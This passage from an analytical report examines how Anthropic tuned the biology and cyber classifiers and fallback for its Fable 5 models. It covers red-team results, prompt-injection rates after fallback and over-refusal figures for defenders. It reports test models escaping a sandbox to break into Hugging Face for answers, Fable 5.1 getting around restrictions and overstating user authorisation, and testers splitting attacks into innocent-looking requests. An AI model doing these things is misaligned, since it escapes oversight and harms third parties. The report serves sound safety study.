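*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline, proposed that the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on models from across the industry. They would then judge how many requests a technique works for, how many people could obtain it, how dangerous the answers are, and whether it works for long tasks or only for a single exchange. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for that last factor. The response would have to match the result, from a patch up to cutting off public access. This process would have suited the Amazon report well, because trying the technique on other models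 early would have tested Anthropic's defence before the government acted rather than after.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, proposed its own rating system, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system is also modeled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared industry scale would save researchers from translating between companies' levels, but it would not settle who scores a jailbreak when a company and a government disagree, as they did in June.

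## Biology questions: from near-total blocking to a narrower rule

While Fable 5 was blocking more programming work after its return, Anthropic was preparing to let it answer more biology questions. At its June launch, Fable 5 had passed almost all of these questions to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic narrowed this block sharply but kept it for most professional research.

### Why the launch block was so wide

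When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave two reasons for doubting that the narrow biological weapons filter on its older models was still enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and its models had become much better at practical scientific work.

Evidence of that improvement had been building up. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, designed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory work with viruses. Researchers at Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them. The comparison was demanding because the experts had answered questions in their own specialities.

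For the launch, Anthropic added a test based on a simple virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They could not have memorised the answers, because the variants came from unpublished work by Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. However, shell assembly is the easiest trait to predict in this setting, and someone who predicted it correctly would still be far from having a working weapon.

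The research group Epoch AI has questioned whether AI companies' biology tests resemble real weapons work. In one common test, models look for errors that the test's designers inserted into published lab protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Epoch AI also found that many questions in another test resembled a science quiz, but it considers the virology test harder and less artificial. The virology and viral shell tests are therefore better evidence than most, but neither shows whether a person with the model's help could do the work in a laboratory.

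### Medicines that look like weapons

Even a perfect measure of the model's abilities would not help a classifier identify who is asking. Anthropic gives two examples to explain why it finds biology questions so hard to sort. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

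Medical research can also lead to poisons. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has warned for years about the misuse of synthetic biology, showed a reporter conversations in which chatbots from several companies gave him dangerous information. Dance writes in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin adapted from a cancer drug in one of these conversations. Esvelt knows what to ask for and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so his chats don't show what a novice could achieve, but they do suggest that a classifier cannot treat a request as safe just because it starts from a medicine.

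Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research. It cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This disguise fails if the classifier also blocks ordinary research. That is the best argument for such a wide block, but it applies much better to virology projects, which can hide work on making a virus more dangerous, than to questions about cholesterol tests, which can hardly hide anything.

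Anthropic accepted the mistaken blocks because it thought a single failure in biology could be catastrophic. It also said waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The revised classifier came 59 days after the launch, so that estimate was about right.

### The revision of 7 August

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking had become a running joke by August. Some users had more serious complaints because harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

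Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail. After retraining the classifier, Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests across its products, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and it could help doctors and nurses with more clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

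The 85% is an average, and the figure probably differs a lot between these groups. If, for example, 850 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks came from health and homework questions and the other 150 from professional research, Anthropic could reach 85% by unblocking every question in the first group and none in the second. A virologist would then notice no change.

Fallbacks had also become less disruptive, because blocked requests now went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. A better fallback model also helps attackers, who get its answers when the classifier blocks their requests. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and cannot help a malicious user as much. The classifier's security value depends on that difference, so it shrinks if the fallback model's abilities get closer to Fable 5's.

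### Whether the first margin was wasted

If Anthropic could remove 85% of the blocks without making Fable 5 less safe, most of the original margin must have been adding very little security by August. This is plausible given the kinds of questions it unblocked, since few attackers would get far by pretending to ask about their own blood test. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many attacks the classifier missed before or after the change, and "generally trigger" could describe a classifier that misses one attack in a thousand or one in ten.

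Even a few extra missed attacks could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100,000 biology requests are harmful and that the June classifier blocked 90,000 of them all. An 85% cut in blocks would leave 13,500 requests blocked and let 76,500 more through. If the August classifier misses no more attacks than the June one did, blocking those 76,500 requests added no security. If it misses two more, the June classifier was blocking about 38,000 harmless requests for each extra attack it stopped.

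That trade-off would be absurd for catching a request to fix ordinary code, but it might be reasonable in biology. If each mistaken fallback does a dollar's worth of harm, the wide margin is worthwhile when a missed attack does more than about $38,000 of damage on average. For a disaster costing a trillion dollars, a missed attack would reach that average if it had about a one in 26 million chance of causing the disaster. The true chance may well be lower, because most attackers would lack the skill or materials to succeed even with the model's answer, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

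Anthropic made the classifier narrower and more accurate at the same time, so the 85% cut also doesn't show that the June margin was a mistake. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end of the scale, and Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. If most of the improvement came from accuracy, the June classifier could not have let the same questions through without also letting through some attacks. Blocking those questions would then have been a sensible stopgap until retraining made it unnecessary.

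### The missing measurement

To find out, Anthropic would need to run the same requests through three classifiers: the narrow one it used on older models, the broad one from June and the revised one from August. If the narrow classifier misses only slightly more attacks than the June one, the wide margin added little security from the start. If the narrow classifier misses many more but the August one does not, the margin was useful until the retraining replaced it. If the August classifier misses clearly more attacks than the June one, users got their answers back partly through weaker security.

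The harmful test requests should include some disguised to exploit the new rules. Once a classifier allows clinical and educational questions, attackers have a reason to pose as doctors and teachers. Neither plainly worded requests nor jailbreaks written to beat the June classifier would reveal this weakness. Testers should therefore have equal time to adapt their attacks to each classifier, and Anthropic should report how long they needed as well as how often they succeeded.

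Such a test would need about 2,300 harmful requests per classifier, with a separate set for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same requests for every classifier would usually reduce that number. Testers would also need a sample of harmless requests, sorted by topic, so they could tell if blocking had fallen for health questions but not for researchers' questions.

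Counting missed attacks is not quite enough, because a blocked attacker still gets an answer from Opus 5. Experts should compare that answer with Fable 5's. If Opus 5 gives nearly the same help, missing the request did little harm. Anthropic could publish the resulting rates without the requests or answers, much as it did with its tests of the constitutional classifiers.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

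Anthropic offers vetted access to professional researchers. In June it planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. This plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program.

The programme started slowly. On 27 August Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants and was working with the US government to set up access. In early September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, still described the programme as invite-only. Later in the year, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for access to that model, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

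The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes the safeguards for participants as "more permissive for biology-related work", so some of their requests may still be blocked. Including Opus and Sonnet implies that the ordinary versions of these weaker models restrict some biology, so a researcher who falls back from Fable to Opus may run into a second set of safeguards.

Anthropic offers the programme to life science professionals in organisations that it has vetted. On its sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, it promises to notify people whose organisation may be eligible. OpenAI has a similar programme and lists its requirements in more detail. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation, and their research must fit its mission. They must also be willing to supply further documents. These checks are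 a sensible way to keep out impostors, but they favour people at established institutions over independent researchers, who may have an equally good purpose but nobody to vouch for it.

Researchers outside Anthropic's programme can still use Opus, and some get it free. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists at academic and non-profit institutions, but limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models. It had set a similar limit in July on grants to study rare diseases, though it said projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

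How much these researchers lose depends on the task. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that in a blind comparison, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The gap looks much smaller in a later test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, where Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than both, at 79.1%.

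If this result holds for other kinds of molecular design, researchers lose little by having to use Opus, as long as Opus's own safeguards let their work through. But the restriction on Fable would then also withhold little from an attacker who can use Opus. Anthropic may have found larger differences between the models on dangerous tasks, and those would matter more for the decision.

Another lab may also be unable to repeat an analysis if a classifier diverted some of its steps to a second model. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback.

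Drug companies have another reason to care who gets access, because Anthropic may become a competitor. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reported in July that Anthropic planned to develop its own drugs. Anthropic's protein designers had already used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and found strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Anthropic can supervise its own staff far more closely than strangers on the internet, so giving them wider access is defensible on safety grounds, but the company would also be deciding which of its competitors may use its best models for drug design.

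## Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2: a wide margin with fewer mistaken blocks

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it kept Fable 5's biology safeguards and changed the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic said it had chosen "a wider safety margin" because the new model was better at hacking, but it also reported 60% fewer false positives on cybersecurity requests. These claims seem to contradict each other, because a wider margin should block more harmless requests.

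### Wider than Opus 5's, more accurate than Fable 5's

The two statements compare Fable 5.1 with different models. Anthropic says in the system card that the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, a less capable model released in the meantime. It mentions the wider margin straight after the comparison with Opus 5, so it probably means wider than Opus 5's.

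The reported figure compares against Fable 5 at launch. The classifier that Anthropic added in July flagged more harmless coding requests than the June one, so people who used Fable 5 over the summer may have noticed a bigger improvement than the figure suggests.

Two tests that Anthropic ran with the safeguards off show why it guards Fable 5.1 more heavily than Opus 5. One is the Firefox test it also used in June. In the other, the model gets a starting point in an open-source program and has to find a flaw and exploit it.

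| Test without safeguards | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: trials that produced a working attack | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Open-source programs: trials that found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source programs: times the model took control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |

The three models found flaws about equally often, but Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting them. A missed request for attack code can therefore do more harm on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5, so the break-even rule justifies blocking more harmless requests to stop it. The number of extra blocks is a matter of judgement, because nobody can convert a test score into an amount of damage. Anthropic still places the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, though it says the model is getting closer to the higher one.

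### Permission to search source code

Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards were set to block. Opus 5 allowed this first, and Anthropic wrote in Opus 5's system card that the model's safeguards otherwise matched Fable 5's. Since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same rule on source code, the extra blocking on Fable 5.1 probably comes from a more cautious classifier rather than a longer list of forbidden topics.

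Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that this rule also stops some people who examine binaries for innocent reasons.

In the table above, Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5.1, which suggests that the new permission weakens security only slightly. But every starting point in that test came with an input known to crash the program, so the test doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 can find flaws that Opus 5 would miss. Anthropic's June comparison with weaker models had the same gap.

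The new rule permits most of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June by asking Fable 5 to fix code. From September, anyone could ask a more capable model to find vulnerabilities directly. If that was safe enough, blocking the Amazon technique in July probably prevented very little harm, though it may have helped satisfy the government.

### How much of the improvement came from the rule

Anthropic counts only unintended blocks as false positives, so a change in the rules can change the count even if the classifier is no more accurate.

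Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 blocked 100 harmless security requests, of which 50 were searches of source code and 50 were other defensive work. Fable 5.1 allows all the searches but still blocks 40 of the other requests. Under the new rules, false positives fell from 100 to 40, a 60% drop. However, Fable 5's rules called for blocking the searches, so if each model is judged by its own rules, false positives fell only from 50 to 40, a 20% drop. Users gain the same amount either way, but only the 20% figure measures how much better the classifier became at following its rules.

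Anthropic's own tests suggest that the improvement was real, not just a matter of definition. Anthropic sampled sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out those with purely defensive work, such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. Anthropic had never meant to block this work. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5.

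Even here, Anthropic partly credits its revised policy. That makes sense, because a request to patch a flaw closely resembles a request to find one. As long as the classifier had to block searches for flaws, it was bound to block some patching too. Removing a topic from the blocked list therefore also helps people who work on neighbouring topics, and adding one hurts them.

In a separate test on requests to find vulnerabilities, Fable 5.1 blocked about as many defensive requests as Opus 5 did at launch. The wider margin therefore made no measurable difference, compared with Opus 5, to people searching source code for vulnerabilities. It mostly affected people doing routine defensive work, who are the least likely to be dangerous.

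### Refusals by the model itself

Anthropic measures over-refusal separately from these figures, with the classifiers switched off. The test uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 declined 0% of them on the API without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai, compared with 0.01% and 0.59% for Fable 5.

As in June, these figures exclude work the classifiers divert to another model. There was also hardly any over-refusal left to remove.

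The same tests do show the tradeoff in the model's own caution, because Anthropic also measured its answers to harmful requests. On the API, 5.33% of those answers gave some help with the harm. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the share was 0.47%. So the instructions prevented 4.86 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and added 0.34 refusals per 100 harmless ones.

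If one request in 10,000 were harmful, there would be about 700 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. The true number is probably much lower, because the harmless requests in the test were all on sensitive subjects and most ordinary requests are not. The harm prevented may also be smaller, because Anthropic grades strictly. Many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

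### Attacks on the new safeguards

Anthropic repeated its June test with an automated attacker, which again had up to 400 calls per task and could go back and retry after a block. Each task takes place in a sealed environment and has a concrete goal, such as stealing data. An automatic check confirms whether the attacker achieved it.

Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and rerun the older models, so this result is not comparable with the 5% success rate it reported for Fable 5 in June. Equal robustness is a good result for safeguards that block fewer harmless requests and protect a stronger model. But the tasks involve things like ransomware, which are far from the line Anthropic moved between blocked and allowed requests, so the test provides little evidence about requests close to that line.

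Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to use Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted repair work and that the other ten consisted of requests that its rules allow individually. Four of those ten ended in a working attack, but a second, less capable model had supplied the decisive steps.

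Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help. That may be right, but testing it would mean giving the same testers only a weaker model and the same amount of time.

Using a wider margin to stop this kind of attack would block many harmless requests. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, so the testers left it out. Their requests then looked like ordinary defensive or educational work, and a classifier that is given only one such request can't block it without also blocking the same request from everyone else.

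Another company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, which tests AI security, used an automated attacker trained on many strategies to request information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects. Gray Swan got useful answers to two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes in 100 queries is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

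Anthropic reports Gray Swan's result as a success for the safeguards, and it clearly is one for the harmful queries. The dual-use result also has a drawback. If a trained attacker could get useful answers to only two of 100 dual-use queries, a defender who asks the same questions honestly will probably do no better.

Gray Swan also gave its attacker 24 files of code with known flaws. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but not to produce a working attack. Anthropic did not count this as a failure, because its rules now allow the model to identify flaws and write such inputs. This rule change reduced the number of jailbreaks as well as false positives, because a permitted answer cannot count as a jailbreak. A fair comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 would judge both models' answers by the same rules.

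Anthropic found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 that would rate as critical on its severity scale. A critical jailbreak must be powerful, broad, easy to use and easy to find, so the model could still have serious jailbreaks that work on only a few tasks or require skill.

### The gap on a benchmark

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any difference between their scores should come from the safeguards or from chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which models complete tasks by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards apparently kept Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

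More tasks than that may have triggered a fallback, because Opus 4.8 can finish some of the tasks passed to it. Some of the lost tasks may have involved security work that Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic says the classifiers triggered so consistently on its dedicated hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

### How fallback can make users less safe

Fallback is meant to protect the public from users who want to misuse the model. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and safety depends on how well the model doing the work resists hidden instructions. Anthropic first reported injection tests that included fallback with Fable 5.1. In most of these tests, the successful attacks came mainly or entirely through the weaker fallback model.

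Some rates in this table are calculated from Anthropic's published percentages, so they are approximate. All of them are for Fable 5.1 without its special protections against injection.

| Test | Share handled by a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded after fallback | Attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 95% | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
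| Web browsing | 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

In the browsing test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after a fallback, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. About one in six attacks succeeded after a fallback to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than one in 100 while Fable 5.1 was still running. In another test, where the model controlled a computer through its screen, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, one of them after a fallback.

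The older coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 overall, but only 0.3% on Sonnet 5, a weaker model that never fell back in that test. People who coded with Fable 5.1, Anthropic's strongest public model, were therefore easier to attack in this way than people who used Sonnet 5.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan had trained the older coding attacker on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic had developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, so both sets of attacks were likely to suit a model of that generation. The requests that fell back may also have differed from those that didn't. Fallback made no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks chosen because they work on many models. The danger may therefore come mostly from attacks tailored to older models, but real attackers can practise on those models too, since they are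 public.

A hidden instruction to steal data resembles hacking, so in some cases the attack itself may trigger the cyber classifier. The classifier would have correctly detected something suspicious, but the system would then pass the task to a model more likely to follow the instruction.

Anthropic's protections against injection include detectors that inspect incoming content. These detectors cut the success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% for the older coding attacker and from about 57% to 12.8% for the stronger one. With the strongest protections on, none of the browsing attacks succeeded. Anthropic runs such detectors in many of its own products, so the risk is probably greatest for companies that build their own software on the API, turn on fallback and add no detectors.

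Every harmless coding task that the cyber classifier diverts goes to a model that is easier to hijack. Blocking more requests therefore adds some security against malicious users but makes innocent users somewhat less secure. In the break-even rule, that loss belongs in H, the harm from a mistaken block. Stopping the task instead of diverting it would avoid the danger but interrupt the user's work.

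Falling back to a more robust model would be better, but the model that best protects users from attacks may also be more useful to attackers. Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5 and cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, presumably because Opus 5 is much better at writing attacks. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 succeeded about six times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its different classifiers interact.

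Fallback also affected Anthropic's general audit of the model's behaviour, in which other models play users and try to provoke misconduct. Fable 5.1 with fallback scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 without it, because the classifier sent older models some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, and the older models answered them. Older models are less able to help with anything dangerous, so the effect on actual harm may be small.

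Mistaken blocks may also give a model that works for hours on its own more occasions to get around its restrictions. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company. Some of these cases involved safety classifiers, and the model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks. The new release was again one model in two forms, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public one (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as Fable 5.1's.

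The earlier 60% covers only false positives in cybersecurity, while the 55% covers all blocked requests, including some the classifier may have been right to block. The two figures therefore can't be combined to conclude that Anthropic had removed about 82% of mistaken blocks since June.

If the safeguards are as strong as before, more than half of what Fable 5.1 blocked in those tests no longer needed blocking ten weeks later. As with the biology classifier, only a side-by-side test could show whether the old margin had been too wide or a better classifier had made it unnecessary.

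The remaining blocks may be worse for users than before. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications still send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Fable's score on one demanding coding test has risen from 32.4% to 49.1%, so a programmer whose work goes to Opus 4.8 by mistake now loses more. Users may also still be more vulnerable to prompt injection after a diversion, because the cyber fallback has not changed.

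Fable 5.2 appeared to lose little overall on one scientific test, Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the two tests use different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the safeguards had become less disruptive.

In biology, the stronger model gives Anthropic a reason to keep the safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from the system card in which people had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with a model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the Mythos 5.2 results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. The two models differed much less in protein design. However, no team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

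Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the next level of biological risk, but complains that it is unclear what score would have shown otherwise. The width of a safety margin raises the same problem. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, then blocked far less with Fable 5.2, which is even more capable. Both decisions may have been right, but outsiders cannot check them against a rule that Anthropic set in advance.

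Anthropic also made an exception to its rule of keeping Fable traffic for 30 days. It is developing a system that would run automated safety checks on data stored by the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data. Their traffic still goes through the classifiers, but not through the later checks best suited to catching a task split into innocent-looking pieces, the method Trajectory Labs used.

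## Security professionals who were blocked, and access by vetting

A wide safety margin in cybersecurity hinders the people who defend computer systems more than it does most users, because their everyday questions look like an attacker's. Many of them have complained, but hardly anyone has counted the refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI now loosen their safeguards for professionals whose identity and work they have checked.

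### Complaints about Claude

When Fable 5 came out in June, Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, said it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* reports her complaint and others from the same week. One researcher triggered the safeguards by asking for a code review. Matt Suiche, who works at the security start-up Tolmo, found that even asking for "secure code" led to the weaker model. Suiche still thought Anthropic was right to start with safeguards that caught too many people and relax them later.

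Suiche suspected that the safeguards reacted to keywords. Their first stage reads the model's internal activations, and they don't use a list of words, but a classifier that has learned to associate security vocabulary with danger can look much like a keyword filter to a user.

Complaints continued after Anthropic had cut false positives. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to one of his own projects. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he finished it with GLM 5.3, part of a Chinese family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic had said in October that anyone could use its public models to find flaws in their own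 source code, so the block was probably a mistake, but the engineer did not name the Claude model he was using.

These anecdotes show that such blocks happen, but not how often. People whose requests go through have no reason to write about it.

### The Hugging Face responders

The most serious case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company's responders wanted to use AI to help reconstruct what the agent had done.

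The responders first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, and any passwords in it, inside the company.

Later accounts add details that may be true but that Hugging Face did not report. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that blocked the requests. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes that changing models delayed the response. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

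Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent had attacked it. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, explains on the website of the security training organisation SANS that the attackers were two OpenAI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some of their refusals reduced. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

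The incident therefore supports both sides of the argument over safeguards. The intruders got in because safeguards were missing, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later testing that those on its public products would have prevented the attack. Working safeguards then hindered the people investigating the intruders.

### Counting refusals of defensive work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals among 2,390 requests that students had made to AI models during a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta.

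The models most often refused to help with some of the most useful work. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. But the published rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word, so these requests account for only about an eighth of all refusals. A predictor based on a request's overall meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. One based on attack words and claims of permission did so 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Suiche's keyword theory therefore explains little of what happened with these older models too.

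Students who said they had permission, for example by saying they were on the defending team, got more refusals (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed these claims from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves mainly caused the extra refusals, rather than students making them when asking for something sensitive. The models had apparently learned that attackers often claim to be authorised.

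These figures do not measure the wide safety margins of 2026, because the study covers models from 2024 and over-refusal by the models themselves rather than blocks by separate classifiers. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, so the share of outright refusals was lower than 12.2%.

### The "safety penalty" argument

Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, says such refusals impose a "safety penalty" on defenders that attackers avoid. The argument depends on how far the two groups need the same skills, whether a classifier can tell them apart, and what attackers can use instead.

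Defenders need some of the skills that attackers use. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report on AI refusals in cybersecurity, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, who argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent flaw may be out of an attacker's reach or appear only in a rare configuration.

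However, attackers and defenders need only some of the same skills. According to Cycode, a security company with vetted access, the uses that Anthropic prohibits outright, such as ransomware, have little or no defensive value. Even in dual-use work, attackers need a working attack, while defenders can often install a fix without one. In Anthropic's June tests, falling back to Opus 4.8 removed most of the new model's advantage in writing attacks but little of its advantage in reproducing known flaws. Defenders' need for shared skills is therefore a good argument against blocking code review or malware analysis, but a weaker one against blocking attack code for the general public.

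A classifier also cannot detect whether somebody has permission to test a system. This doesn't justify answering everyone who claims to be a defender, because an attacker can easily make the same claim. Developers have to check permission outside the conversation, and an identity check is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test.

Bianco points out that attackers can choose open-weight models that rarely refuse, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, or strip the safety training out of a model. He also thinks these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with the frontier. If he is right, defenders can use them too, and a refusal by Fable mainly leaves them with the work of setting up an alternative. If the open models are much weaker, a refusal sets defenders back more, but it also denies attackers a valuable tool. Refusals would set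 defenders back a lot without hindering attackers only if attackers had good substitutes that defenders could not use.

Bianco argues that most organisations, unlike Hugging Face, whose business includes running open-weight models, could not set one up in the middle of a break-in. That is plausible for a hospital or a small company, but less so for a security firm. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his company already looks for flaws on local systems to keep its findings in-house.

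### How vetting changes the best threshold

The strongest parts of this argument concern people who have legitimate work to do, and a developer can give those people a different threshold. So even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't follow that everyone should have looser safeguards.

Attackers should be rarer among people the developer has checked, which raises the best threshold for that group. Take the bell-curve model again, with 100 harmful requests in a million and a missed attack 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that verified professionals send 200,000 of the requests but only two of the harmful ones. The formula then gives each group its own threshold:

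| Group | Best threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with one threshold | 1.50 | 66,800 (6.7%) | 6.7 of 100 |
| Verified professionals | 2.27 | 2,300 (1.2%) | 0.5 of 2 |
| Everyone else | 1.43 | 60,800 (7.6%) | 5.7 of 98 |

With two thresholds, the developer blocks about 3,700 fewer harmless requests and misses slightly fewer attacks. Professionals benefit greatly, while everyone else is blocked slightly more often. The gain would be larger if a mistaken block harms a professional more than an ordinary user, as it probably does.

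The looser threshold for verified users misses 23% of attacks, compared with 6% for unverified users. Anyone who takes over a verified account is therefore about four times as likely to succeed on each try.

### What Anthropic checks and unlocks

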